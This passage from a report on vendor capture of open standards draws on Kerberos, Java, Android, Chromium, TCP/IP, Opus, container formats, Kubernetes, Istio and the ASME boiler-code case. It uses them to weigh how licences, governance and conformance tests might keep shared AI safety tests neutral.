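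Microsoft loosened these terms in 2002. A message on Samba's mailing list quotes a notice, published with a new description of the PAC, that gave everyone a royalty-free right under Microsoft's copyrights to implement the specification. A copyright licence alone would not settle any question about patents. The new description also left 19 of the 31 entries in its main data structure unexplained, labelling them only "Reserved". Brezak wrote that Windows did not use the reserved entries to decide what a user could access. A server that only needed to read a PAC could therefore probably manage without them, but a rival that wanted to issue PACs had less information to work from.

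In February 2002 Microsoft told the Commission that it had submitted this description to the IETF. The Commission found only an Internet-Draft from October of that year, which anyone can file and which has no official standing. The draft, by Brezak, also did not permit derivative works, so others could not develop the text into their own standard. The Commission thought that the draft contained even less information than the 2000 version.

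Kerberos was one of several protocols that Microsoft handled this way. The Commission found that Microsoft had also extended LDAP, the standard protocol for looking up users and resources in a directory, without disclosing the extensions. In 2002, after settling a competition case in the United States, Microsoft began to license some of its protocols for communication between personal computers and servers. The licences did not cover communication between servers, which a Windows network also depends on.

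### Reverse engineering and the competition case

Samba's developers reverse engineered the missing details by studying how Windows behaved and writing code to match it. More than two years after Windows 2000 came out, their list of unfinished tasks still included software that could interpret the PAC. Samba 3.0, released in autumn 2003, let a Linux or Unix server join a Windows 2000 network as an ordinary member, but not manage one. The official guide's answer to users who hoped for that ability was "maybe or maybe never!"

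In March 2004 the European Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. According to the Commission's later summary, Microsoft had refused since October 1998 to give makers of competing server systems the information they needed to work with Windows. The fine of nearly €500 million also covered a separate abuse involving media players. Arnold & Porter's *Microsoft* (2007) reports that the Court of First Instance upheld the decision in September 2007. Microsoft now publishes a full specification of the Privilege Attribute Certificate (PAC), and Samba has been able to manage a Windows network itself since version 4.0, released in December 2012.

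Copyleft, Vetter's remedy for over-implementation, would have forced Microsoft to publish the source of its extension only if Windows contained MIT's code. A licence on MIT's program could not bind a company that wrote its own program from the IETF's text. Microsoft also did not break the standard by using the field, because Kerberos leaves authorisation data to extensions. The weakness was in the specification, which allowed a vendor to put essential information in an optional field without documenting it. A shared format for AI test results could have the same weakness if it included a free-form field for vendors' own data and the leading vendor's tools began to require data in that field.

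### Java and the test that Apache could not run

Java is a programming language and the platform that runs its programs. Sun Microsystems created it, and Oracle took it over when it bought Sun in 2010. Programmers expect a Java program to run on any compatible platform, so it matters a great deal who decides what is compatible. The Java Community Process (JCP) approves the specifications. One company leads each specification and also supplies its official conformance test, the Technology Compatibility Kit. Sun, and then Oracle, did this for Java SE, the main edition.

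In 2005 the Apache Software Foundation began work on Harmony, an independent implementation of Java SE under the Apache 2.0 licence. To certify it, Apache needed a licence for the test kit. Sun offered one with field-of-use limits, which restricted the kinds of device on which people could run the certified software. Open-source licences must allow any use, so Apache could not accept these limits and still release a certified Harmony under Apache 2.0.

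The kit affected users' legal protection as well as the right to call Harmony compatible. The Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* concludes that nobody could distribute an independent open-source implementation and also protect its users from intellectual property lawsuits by the company leading the specification. Without certification, Harmony's users therefore took a legal risk that users of Sun's own version did not. Apache 2.0's patent grant could not remove that risk, because Sun had not contributed to Harmony.

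Members of the JCP sign an agreement about how they will license specifications and tests. Apache argued that Sun had been violating this agreement since August 2006 and had also broken public promises made by its own officers. Oracle continued Sun's policy. No court ruled on Apache's reading of the agreement.

Apache was in a strong position to win such a dispute from within the Java Community Process (JCP). It had served for ten years on the executive committee that votes on Java specifications, had won the JCP's "Member of the Year" award four times, and had recently been re-elected with 95% support. It also maintained nearly 100 Java components that other companies used. When Java SE 7 came up for a vote in December 2010, Apache urged the committee to reject it, saying that its licence terms ruled out independent open-source versions. According to Apache, most members, including Oracle,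 had publicly said that such restrictions had no place in the JCP.

The committee approved Java SE 7 and Java SE 8 anyway. Many of its members sold products built on Java and had waited years for a new version, so rejecting the specification might have hurt them more than it hurt Oracle. Two members who sat as individuals, Doug Lea and Tim Peierls, resigned over the licensing. *Apache Leaves Java Community Process* (Babcock, 2010) quotes Peierls as saying he first abstained, then switched to no, "dismayed by Oracle's silence" about the terms.

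The Apache Software Foundation left the Java Community Process on 9 December 2010, according to its *Apache And The Java Community Process*, and withdrew its representatives from every Java specification. It closed Harmony the following year. The code remained open under a licence that let people reuse it, and Google had already used some of Harmony's libraries in Android. But the licence could not provide Java certification, which Android did not have.

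Releasing Harmony under the GPL would not have solved the problem, because the GPL does not allow extra restrictions on use either. Sun offered the test kit on easier terms to GPL projects that derived most of their code from OpenJDK, its own open-source version of Java. A project could be certified this way only by giving up its independence from Sun's code, which would have left Java with fewer implementations from separate code bases.

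Harmony needed a test kit that open-source projects could use on acceptable terms, and a practical way to enforce any promise to provide one. W3C's arrangement comes closer to meeting these needs because it lets developers use its unmodified tests to claim conformance. An AI laboratory could face the same problem as Apache if a vendor published a test harness under the MIT licence but kept the certification tests, or the right to issue certificates, under separate terms.

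### Android's open code and closed services

Android, Google's operating system for phones and tablets, ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices, both in Europe and worldwide, in July 2018. Google publishes the source code of each new version, most of it under Apache 2.0, and anyone may change it and build a fork. The open code covers the basic functions of a phone but not Google's own apps and services, such as the Play Store, from which most people outside China get their Android apps.

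The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) describes how Google used these closed parts to control what phone makers did with the open code. A maker that wanted the Play Store had to sign a distribution agreement and install Google's search app and Chrome browser. Before signing, it had to accept an anti-fragmentation agreement, which required all its Android-based devices to meet the technical standards Google publishes in the Compatibility Definition Document.

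Google's compatibility requirement covered even devices that carried none of its apps. A company with twenty phone models could not try an incompatible Android fork on one of them without risking access to the Play Store on the other nineteen. Android's open licence allowed the company to use the fork, but the company had signed away that right to get the Play Store.

Google also moved much of what made Android useful into closed code. Many apps rely on Google's proprietary programming interfaces, which let an app use functions that Google provides. The gap between these interfaces and the basic open code widened throughout the period the Commission investigated. Many apps did not work properly on a fork without the interfaces, and their developers had to pay to fix them. A phone maker could get the interfaces only by signing the distribution agreement, which required it to accept the ban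 on forks.

Amazon tried to enter the market with Fire OS, a fork of Android. Six of the largest phone makers refused to build devices for it, telling Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Google argued that Fire OS had failed for other reasons, including its lack of the Play Store. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted that there might be other reasons but noted that they also stemmed from Google's commercial policy. It found that the agreements had in any case deprived Fire OS of those makers as customers. That finding does not prove that Fire OS would have succeeded without the agreements, but the court held that the Commission did not have to prove this.

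### Google's defence and the fine

Google justified the agreements mainly by arguing that incompatible versions would split Android. This is a real danger for any shared platform, because developers would have to adapt their apps to each version and might stop supporting the smaller ones. Google argued that the courts should have considered whether Android would have grown so quickly without the agreements, and pointed to other open-source operating systems whose developers had done less to prevent fragmentation.

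The Commission had already accepted part of this argument. It did not object to compatibility rules for devices that carried Google's apps, only to the ban on selling other devices with incompatible forks. The General Court thought that Google could protect its reputation by less drastic means, such as keeping the names "Google" and "Android" off devices with incompatible forks. Google said that trademarks would not be enough to prevent confusion, but the judges found that it had given no detailed evidence for this. They also held that Google could not complain of others benefiting from its technology, because it had chosen to publish the code.

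In July 2018 the Commission fined Google about €4.34 billion. It found that Google had abused its dominant position in four ways:

- requiring phone makers to install its search app in order to get the Play Store;
- requiring them to install Chrome as well;
- making its apps conditional on the anti-fragmentation agreements;
- sharing advertising revenue with phone makers and network operators on condition that they installed no competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

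In September 2022 the General Court annulled the finding on revenue sharing, partly because the Commission had not given Google a proper hearing on it, and set the fine at €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) announced on 2 July 2026 that that court had dismissed Google's appeal, which ended the case. Such appeals concern only points of law, so the Court of Justice left the General Court's findings of fact unchanged.

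By then, Google had changed its contracts. *Annex C Google OEMs agreements*, by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes separate licences for the search app and Chrome, which phone makers may install on all, some or none of their devices. In Europe, makers pay Google a fee for each device that carries its other apps, according to the CMA's *Appendix E Google agreements with device manufacturers and app developers*. To get those apps, they must still commit to the Compatibility Definition Document. Google therefore continues to decide what counts as a compatible Android phone, which the Commission never disputed.

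Android's basic code has been open since 2008, but regulators are still intervening over access to Android's functions. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI assistants, including voice activation and the ability to carry out tasks in a user's apps. The order rests on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large digital platforms. BTW Media reports that rivals must get access on terms comparable to those for Gemini, Google's own assistant, and that most of the changes are due by August 2027.

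A copyleft licence would probably have made little difference. It would have required phone makers to publish their changes to Android, but Google's apps are separate programs and could have stayed closed. Android's core, the Linux kernel, is a large body of code that belongs mostly to other people and is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, a copyleft licence, yet Google still imposed the anti-fragmentation agreements. A standard term that stopped a vendor from making its other products conditional on exclusive use of its own version would have addressed the problem directly, but none of the six common licences contains one.

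### Chromium and the web

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Most of its code has a BSD licence, and rival browsers such as Microsoft Edge, Opera, Brave and Vivaldi also use it. Chromium includes a browser engine, which turns a website's code into what the user sees. Developers test their websites on the engines that most visitors have, so the leading engine's behaviour easily becomes a de facto standard, as it did with the web feature for checking scripts.

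Google's position depends partly on distribution. The Court of Justice of the European Union records the Commission's finding that from August 2012 Google tied Chrome to the Play Store and the Google Search app. The Commission concluded that this gave Chrome an advantage competing mobile browsers could not offset. The courts also accepted that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones. Rivals could copy the browser engine without gaining Chrome's place on the home screen.

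Google also employs most of the programmers who work on Chromium, so it largely decides which new features the engine gets and when. If Chrome adds a feature and websites start to use it, other browsers come under pressure to support it, whether or not a standards body has approved it. Browsers built on Chromium receive the feature with the next update unless their developers remove it. These browsers also weaken the kind of check that stopped Web SQL, because several browsers that share one engine provide little independent evidence that a specification works.

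The dispute over Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC) shows both Google's influence and its limits. Google began testing FLoC in Chrome in 2021. It sorted people into groups by the websites they visited, so that advertisers could target groups instead of tracking individuals. Critics said it would create new ways to profile people. Brave and Vivaldi disabled it in their browsers, and Mozilla, whose Firefox browser has its own engine, did not adopt it. Google abandoned FLoC in January 2022 and proposed a different system called Topics.

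Google's defenders can fairly cite such cases. The BSD licence let Brave and Vivaldi refuse a feature without asking permission or writing their own browser engine. A company that licensed a closed engine from Google would not have had that right. It is harder to judge how much their refusal contributed to Google's retreat, because privacy groups and other browser makers objected at the same time.

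But removing a feature takes a rival much less work than keeping one that Google deletes. Switching off FLoC added almost nothing to a rival's maintenance work. Chrome has phased out Manifest V2, an older system for browser extensions on which some of the most powerful ad blockers relied. By contrast with FLoC, a rival that wants to keep supporting Manifest V2 has to maintain the deleted code itself and make it work with each new version of Chromium. Small browser companies can therefore leave some of Google's additions out of their own products but will struggle to reverse its removals.

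Stricter licensing would not reduce Google's control of the Blink browser engine, since Google already publishes the code. Parts of Blink are already under a weak copyleft licence because they come from an older project, KHTML. Copyleft ensures that rivals can see Google's work, but they would still need the staff to develop the engine differently.

Chromium is also the least clear example of capture among the four cases. Firefox and Apple's Safari use other engines, and people can change browsers in a few minutes. Leaving is hard mainly for website developers, who cannot ignore Chrome while so many of their visitors use it.

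### Comparing the means of control

| Case | Licence on the open code | Means of control | Would copyleft have prevented it? | What outsiders got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerberos | Permissive | Undocumented data that Windows required | Only if Windows contained MIT's code | The format, after reverse engineering and a competition case |
| Java | Apache 2.0 for Harmony | Terms of the official test kit | No | Harmony's code, but no certification |
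| Android | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Closed services and contracts with phone makers | Probably not | Freedom to sell forks, after a competition case |
| Chromium | Mostly BSD | Engineering staff and default distribution | No | The ability to remove features from their own browsers |

Each vendor controlled something that others needed and that the open licence did not cover. This makes the four cases harder to fix than a licence change like the one at Redis, where Valkey's founders needed little beyond the code, which they already had. Even a perfect copy of Harmony or Android lacked something its users needed, a certificate for Harmony and the Play Store for Android. To judge whether an open safety test is at risk, it therefore helps to look at what its users need besides the code, such as a certificate, a hosted service or access to a particular company's models.

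The means of control also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Apache knew which clause it objected to, and phone makers had Google's terms in writing, although the public learned many details only from the Commission's investigation. Samba's developers could see that a ticket had failed but had to work out why. Google's influence over the web is the hardest to detect, because each decision about Chromium may have a reasonable technical explanation and nobody has to sign a contract.

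Competition law achieved more than the licences did in two of the cases, but slowly. Windows 2000 had been on sale for more than seven years when the court upheld the decision on Microsoft's protocols. A group of companies first complained about Android in March 2013, and Google's last appeal failed in July 2026. The Commission also had to show that each company held a dominant position in a market. The maintainer of a widely used AI safety test might sell nothing and so have no market share to measure, even if its decisions affected which companies could sell their models.

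These four cases were chosen because one vendor gained control, so they cannot be used to estimate how often open licensing fails. That would require a count of all comparable standards, including those that stayed shared, such as Kubernetes and Istio, which Google helped to start, and nobody has made one. Some failures are probably missing too, because the users they harmed never noticed.

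## Historical cases in which the standard stayed shared

Most of the open code around Kerberos, Java, Android and Chromium had permissive licences, and one vendor gained control in each case. Competitors have shared other standards for years under the same kinds of licence. These include TCP/IP, the protocols that carry data across the internet, the Opus audio format, and the formats for software containers, which package a program so that it runs the same way on any server. Because the licences are so similar, something else must explain much of the difference.

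### TCP/IP and the Berkeley code

In the 1970s and 1980s, each large computer maker had its own network system. According to *Running Code* (Huston, 2021), customers who bought one vendor's mainframe had to buy the rest of their equipment from the same vendor, which could charge extra for terminals and printers.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also wanted to avoid depending on a single manufacturer, so it chose the Unix operating system for its researchers. In 1980 it began paying the University of California, Berkeley, to improve Unix (McKusick, 1999, *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix*). Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) gave Berkeley an early implementation of TCP/IP, which the programmer Bill Joy built into the system and made faster. Berkeley released the result in August 1983 as 4.2BSD and issued more than 1,000 site licences within 18 months. Most Unix vendors shipped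 4.2BSD instead of AT&T's System V, which had no networking.

In 1985 BBN complained to DARPA that Berkeley was still using a much-altered prototype, and asked that Berkeley switch to BBN's finished code. Berkeley offered to ship both and let users choose. DARPA thought two code bases would cause compatibility problems, so it asked an outside laboratory to compare them. BBN's code handled network congestion better but crashed under some conditions. Berkeley's was more efficient and passed every test, and DARPA kept it.

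This decision gave Berkeley much influence over how TCP/IP worked in practice. But Berkeley was a university working with public money, and it had no line of computers to favour. The agency that paid for the work could also overrule Berkeley, and had just shown that it would listen to a rival.

McKusick explains that until the late 1980s everyone who received the Berkeley code first needed a source licence from AT&T, because the system contained AT&T's code. TCP/IP had therefore spread through the Unix industry before Berkeley released any of it on open terms. Huston describes the Berkeley code as an open-source package that cost users essentially nothing, which might suggest that the permissive licence came earlier than it did.

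Companies that wanted to sell networking products for personal computers found AT&T's fees too high, so they asked Berkeley to release its networking code separately. Berkeley could do this because it had written that code without using AT&T's. In the cover letter for the release, UC Berkeley (1989) told recipients that they could freely redistribute the software. They could also sell modified versions without publishing the source, but they had to keep the copyright notices and credit the university, including in advertising. The university later dropped the advertising requirement, as FreeBSD's *The 4.4BSD Copyright* records.

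Even Microsoft, which had its own TCP/IP implementation, used some of Berkeley's work. Cohen, a Microsoft employee, wrote on a Linux mailing list that the company had written its TCP/IP software from scratch from the published specifications (*Microsoft IP Stack*, 1999). Pietikainen replied the next day that the file-transfer program in Windows 98 contained a University of California copyright notice (*Microsoft IP Stack*, 1999). The two statements can both be true, since that program is separate from the software that implements TCP/IP. Microsoft could implement TCP/IP from the specifications and take a small tool from Berkeley without anyone's approval.

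The licence was limited because Berkeley could give away only its own rights. In 1992 an AT&T subsidiary, Unix System Laboratories, sued a company selling a system based on a larger Berkeley release, and then sued the university. A judge refused to stop distribution. Under the settlement of January 1994, Berkeley removed three of about 18,000 files and made minor changes to others. If AT&T had owned more of the code, the open licence would not have kept the release available.

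### Why the IETF asks for two implementations

TCP/IP had several implementations well before Berkeley's became popular. *TCP and IP bake off* (Postel, 1987) describes events at which programmers connected their implementations and tried to break each other's. Four took part in a demonstration in December 1978 and six in a "bake off" the following month. The rules for April 1980 awarded ten points for communicating with several others at once and 30 for crashing an opponent with messages the specification allowed. When two implementations conflicted, the programmers argued over which was right, and they were as likely to change the specification as the code.

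The IETF later turned this practice into a rule. The Internet Activities Board's *Internet Standards Process* (1992) required two independent implementations that worked together before a specification could reach the second of three stages. Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (1996) added that the implementations had to come from different code bases. Every optional feature had to work in both or be dropped from the specification. If the standard required patented technology, each implementer had to have a separately obtained licence, which showed that the patent holder was not licensing it to just one favoured partner.

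A hypothetical example shows how this rule exposes ambiguity in a specification. Suppose the specification for a safety test calls for reporting the percentage of correct answers, and a model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. One programmer divides by the questions answered and reports 75%, while another divides by all the questions and reports 60%. If everyone uses the first programmer's code, they all get 75% and nobody notices the ambiguity. The owner of that code could later switch to the other method and call the change a bug fix. Two separately written programs would expose the problem early, and the committee could then settle it in the text. The words "different code bases" matter because two copies of the same program would not expose it.

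A second implementation also weakens a vendor that controls the first, because its customers already have somewhere else to go.

The rule can deprive developers of a useful tool, as the argument over Web SQL showed. Maynard (2011) complained on a W3C mailing list that the proposal had died because SQLite, the one database program everyone used, was too good, and called this a "catastrophic failure of the W3C process". In a comment on Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010), Arun Ranganathan replied to a similar complaint that "do what SQLite does" was not a good standard. Browser makers would first have had to agree on a common subset of SQL, and Mozilla did not want changes between SQLite releases to make websites unstable. Maynard was right that developers lost a useful tool, but however good SQLite was, the standard would have changed whenever SQLite did.

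The IETF seldom requires proof that two implementations of a standard work together. Huston counted 4,832 documents on the standards track in August 2021. Of these, 79% were at the first stage, Proposed Standard, which usually requires no implementation, and only 122 had become full Internet Standards. Kerberos version 5 was also a Proposed Standard, so nobody had to show that two implementations agreed on the optional field that Microsoft later used.

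In 2011 the IETF abolished the middle stage and the formal report on compatibility. Huston also says that it dropped its formal requirement for running code that year, which slightly overstates the change. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft that would replace the 1996 rules, still requires two independent implementations before a specification becomes an Internet Standard, though it omits the phrase about different code bases. The draft was close to leaving its working group in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation*.

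Even several independent implementations cannot guarantee that products will follow the standard's text. TCP lets a sender mark some data as urgent, and the original specification contradicted itself about whether the marker pointed to the last urgent byte or the one after it. In 1989 the IETF ruled that it was the last byte. *On the Implementation of the TCP Urgent Mechanism* (Gont and Yourtchenko, 2011) found that almost every implementation used the byte after it, including those of Linux, Microsoft and the systems descended from Berkeley's, and changed the standard to match. No vendor gained from the discrepancy, and programs that shared the mistake worked together. But the case shows that independent programmers may follow existing products rather than the text, because their customers need to communicate with those products.

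TCP/IP also had far more than two implementations by the time it was commercially important. One participant in the mailing-list discussion *Internet history* recalled that, around 1990, he or she had to test software with more than 30 versions of TCP/IP for Microsoft's systems alone. That variety probably did more to prevent capture than the written rule, which the IETF adopted only after Berkeley's main releases.

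### Opus and the authority of its reference code

Opus compresses speech and music, and web browsers use it for calls. The IETF published it in September 2012. Opus combines a speech format from Skype with a music format from Xiph.Org, a non-profit that develops free media formats. Microsoft bought Skype in 2011, while Opus was still being developed, so a company with an interest in internet calls came to own part of the technology.

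The specification includes the full source code of a reference implementation under a BSD licence. The document contains the code as encoded text, which readers can extract with a short command. If the written description contradicts the code, the code takes precedence. As Ertl warned, this can make accidental details of the code binding.

The designers of Opus limited this danger in two ways. They made the standard binding only for the decoder, which turns compressed data back into sound. Anyone may write an encoder that compresses audio better, as long as the standard decoder can play the result. They also judge other decoders mostly by their output. A comparison program checks that a new decoder's output on a set of test recordings is close enough to the reference decoder's. One internal value must match exactly, but programmers can otherwise organise their code as they like. The developers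 of FFmpeg, a widely used media program, wrote their own decoder.

The binding code is also a fixed version that the IETF approved, so Xiph.Org can improve the Opus software that most people download without changing the standard. This prevents the problem that worried Blind and Boehm, in which a maintainer quietly changes the standard by fixing a bug. When developers found errors in the reference decoder, including possible security problems, they took the corrections through the IETF's public review, and the IETF published them in 2017. A shared AI safety test could copy this arrangement with little effort by naming an exact version of the scoring code and requiring a public decision to replace it.

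Patents were a greater threat to Opus than copyright. Xiph.Org, Broadcom and Microsoft all promised to license their Opus patents royalty-free, whereas the licence for H.264's reference software excludes patent rights. The promises cover implementations of the specification as well as the reference code, and a company that sues others over Opus loses its royalty-free licences. Microsoft therefore could not use Skype's patents to charge competitors for making calls with the same format.

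These promises bind only the companies that made them. Qualcomm and others told the IETF that they had patents that might apply to Opus, but the developers' lawyers disagreed. Vectis IP, a patent-licensing company, later invited owners of such patents to join a pool that would seek payment from hardware makers. Opus has nevertheless stayed open to anyone who wants to implement it.

The BSD licence made it easy for companies to put Opus into their products. The patent promises and the IETF's control of the text better explain why Microsoft did not end up in charge. The IETF also let people reuse most of the text, as long as they did not present the result as an IETF standard, so another group could continue both the specification and the code if the IETF stopped maintaining Opus.

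### Docker, CoreOS and the container formats

Docker, a start-up, released its container software in March 2013 under the Apache 2.0 license. Programmers could pack an application into a file, called an image, and run it on any server with Docker installed. Docker's way of storing and running images quickly became a de facto standard. O'Reilly's *Open by design*, written around 2015, reports that even Microsoft was contributing to Docker's project so containers would run on Windows.

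Docker could have kept control of the format because it owned the name, employed the main developers, ran the service from which most people downloaded images, and could change the format whenever it liked. Its partners also began to worry that it was adding functions that competed with their products.

In December 2014 CoreOS, a small company that made a version of Linux for servers, announced a rival to Docker called Rocket and a written specification for containers. CoreOS complained that Docker was turning a simple component into a large platform. It did not fork Docker's code, although the Apache licence would have allowed this. By May 2015 Google, Red Hat and VMware, all much larger companies, were supporting CoreOS's specification as a rival to Docker's format.

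In June 2015 Docker and CoreOS joined about 20 other organisations in what became the Open Container Initiative, under the Linux Foundation. Docker contributed its runtime, the code that starts and isolates containers, along with a draft specification. Work on a common image format followed, and the initiative published version 1.0 of the runtime and image specifications in July 2017.

Docker gave up its power over the formats, but the new image format closely followed its own. *Standards Governance Structures*, a chapter in a legal guide to standards work, explains why this is common. The first draft usually sets the architecture and vocabulary, and later contributors tend to modify it rather than start again. The company that supplied the draft already has products that fit it, while competitors may have to change theirs. Few people ended up using CoreOS's program, and the foundation that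 had taken it over archived it in 2019, but the threat from CoreOS had been enough to open the standard.

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many servers, later dropped direct support for Docker's engine, which was a good test of whether users could leave Docker. Its developers announced the change in December 2020 and made it in 2022. Administrators had to switch to another engine, but they could keep their existing images because other engines could read the shared format.

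Docker kept its name and its download service, Docker Hub. In November 2020 it limited how many images people could download without paying, and many companies had to buy subscriptions or set up their own copies. The open formats let people host images elsewhere but did not entitle them to use Docker's servers for free.

The Apache licence helped by letting Docker's competitors understand its code thoroughly and build products on it. But CoreOS wrote its own program and specification, which it could have done even if Docker's code had been closed. Docker seems to have changed course mainly because companies it needed as partners were ready to support an alternative.

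### Kubernetes and Istio

Google started Kubernetes, and it started Istio with IBM and Lyft. Istio manages the traffic between the parts of a large application, often on top of Kubernetes. Both projects have used Apache 2.0 from the beginning, so any difference between them cannot be due to the licence.

| | Kubernetes | Istio |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | June 2014 | May 2017 |
| Version 1.0 | July 2015 | July 2018 |
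| Move to a neutral foundation | Announced July 2015, accepted March 2016 | Accepted September 2022 |
| Owner of the name before the move | Google | Google, then the Open Usage Commons from July 2020 |
| Conformance programme | From November 2017 | None of the same kind |
| Rivals' main reaction | Adopted it in their own products | Some joined, others built alternatives |

About 13 months after launching Kubernetes, Google announced that it would give the project to a new body, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which came to hold the Kubernetes trademark. Red Hat became a major contributor, and the project's rules now limit any one employer to two of the seven seats on its steering committee. Google also paid for most of the computers used to test the code until 2018, when it gave the foundation $9 million in cloud credits so that others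 could run those computers.

Amazon, Microsoft and Docker had all backed other ways of managing containers, but by the end of 2017 each had announced a Kubernetes product or added support for it. In November 2017 the foundation started certifying products, with more than 30 on the first list. A vendor runs the tests and publishes the results, and a product that passes may use the Kubernetes name. This is close to what Apache had wanted for Java, because the tests are open source and can be used for any kind of device, and a foundation rather than a competitor awards the certificate.

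In July 2020 Google transferred the Istio trademark to the Open Usage Commons, which it had just set up to hold open-source projects' trademarks. IBM objected publicly, saying that the founders had agreed to give Istio to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation once it was mature. Microsoft had already organised a common interface so that users could switch between Istio and its competitors. In August 2020 Microsoft announced a competitor of its own, Open Service Mesh, and promised to give it to the foundation.

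Istio's leaders changed how they assigned steering committee seats the same month. Companies received nine seats in proportion to their contributions, and contributors elected four more members. Google got five of the nine, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat three, and Salesforce one, so Google no longer had a majority on the full committee of 13. Istio joined the foundation in September 2022, more than five years after its launch. Microsoft's developers later closed Open Service Mesh and turned to Istio.

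This comparison is unusually good evidence that governance matters separately from the licence. The licence already let IBM and Microsoft copy and change Istio's code, but they still cared enough about who owned the name to complain or build an alternative. Microsoft's return after the transfer also supports this.

But the two projects differed in more than governance. In 2014 Google was well behind Amazon in cloud sales and had a strong reason to give away software that made it easier to switch providers. Almost every large user of containers needed something like Kubernetes, while many could manage without Istio, which had a reputation for being complicated. Istio also had established competitors at launch, and some of them might have stayed away even if Google had given up the name from the start.

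Google's ownership of the name also did less harm than its critics had feared. IBM, Red Hat and others kept contributing, and Google is not known to have used the trademark to shut out a competitor. The two cases therefore suggest that early neutral ownership makes rivals more willing to rely on a shared project, but they do not show that Kubernetes would have been captured without it.

### Weighing the explanations

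Strong competitors were important in most of these cases. Docker conceded when several large companies had alternatives, and Microsoft's alternatives put pressure on Google over Istio. Yet the powerful companies on Java's committee, which depended on Java for their own products, accepted Oracle's terms. Competitors seem to restrain a vendor only if it is practical for them to stop using its technology.

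Public funding mattered a great deal for TCP/IP because DARPA could settle disputes and paid for code that no single computer maker would have wanted to give its rivals. But the other standards in this section stayed shared without much government money, so such funding is not essential.

Having several implementations protected TCP/IP and made Docker's engine easy to replace. It was not enough for Kerberos, because the other implementations could not read the data that Windows required. It is also not always necessary, since companies that sell Kubernetes mostly package the same code and rely on shared governance and a common test to keep it compatible.

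Neutral ownership of a standard's name is most useful when customers ask for a certificate, as they do with Kubernetes. It matters less for a protocol like TCP/IP, which nobody sells under a controlled brand. Safety tests may also come with certificates, so neutral ownership could matter more for them than it did for TCP/IP.

The effect of the licence is the hardest to assess because licences varied so little. All of these projects used permissive licences, but so did most of the projects that one vendor came to control, so a permissive licence is not enough to prevent capture. Other arrangements kept any one participant from dominating the projects that stayed shared. The licence still mattered, because without it the makers of personal-computer software would have needed AT&T's permission to use Berkeley's code, and Google's competitors could not have sold Kubernetes.

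In all of these cases, the standard stayed shared without copyleft. Vendors could add closed features to Berkeley's code or to Kubernetes, and many did, but customers still expected the products to work with everyone else's. That pressure would be weaker for a safety test, which does not have to work with other products.

These causes are also hard to separate because they often appeared together. Kubernetes had strong competitors, a neutral foundation and a conformance test within about three years, so its history doesn't show how it would have fared with only two of them.

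### Who controls a neutral foundation

Critics argue that neutral foundations can replace control by one vendor with control by a few. *Standards Governance Structures* describes two systems of power in projects at the Linux Foundation. Engineers gain influence over the technical work through their contributions and usually decide by consensus. The companies that pay the highest dues get seats on the board, which controls the budget and strategy. The board and the engineers may want different things.

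High dues pay for staff and discourage companies that are not serious, but they also keep out universities and small companies whose technical work might be valuable. *Standards Governance Structures* notes that some consortia give their founders permanent seats, which encourages early commitment but leaves later members with less say. A company can also join a standards body to slow it down, by proposing endless amendments and disputing every procedural point. In an open-source project, other developers can write more code than the obstructive member, but a standards body has to give that member a fair hearing.

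Foundations have reasonable answers to some of these concerns. A board seat does not normally include the right to approve code, and projects such as Kubernetes limit how many committee seats one company can hold. Large companies would have influence even without a foundation, since they can pay more engineers than anyone else. A foundation at least prevents any one of them from relicensing the project alone, as with Valkey.

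The criticism is strongest when the large members want the same thing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete for cloud customers, so each has a reason to stop the others from steering Kubernetes to their own advantage, and smaller companies benefit from that rivalry. If the leading AI companies all preferred a lenient safety test, their rivalry would not protect outsiders in this way. A foundation could own the name, publish the code under Apache 2.0 and treat every member equally, and still approve a test that suited only its largest members.

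## Court cases on captured safety standards

A non-profit body with members from many companies can approve rules that favour one of them. Three American lawsuits show how companies obtained such rules in codes for boilers, electrical wiring and underground tanks. In each case, a company sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, claiming that a rival had used the code to keep its product off the market. A company that wins such a case normally receives treble damages, or three times its losses.

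### An interpretation of the boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the time of the first case. Because a heating boiler can explode if it runs short of water, the code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these cut-offs for decades. In the mid-1960s a new competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important M&M customer.

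The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes M&M's response. John James, an M&M vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. They worded the letter to get an unfavourable answer, and M&M sent it under another employee's name.

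ASME's staff routinely passed such questions to the subcommittee chairman, so Hardin answered a letter he had helped to write. He could do this without consulting the subcommittee as long as he called the reply "unofficial". An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on ASME's stationery. Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level.

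The appeals court pointed out that this did not follow from the code. Suppose the water falls by one centimetre a minute and the device waits two minutes before acting. If the installer sets it to trigger at least two centimetres above the lowest visible part of the glass, it still cuts off the fuel in time. But M&M told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's product failed ASME's code.

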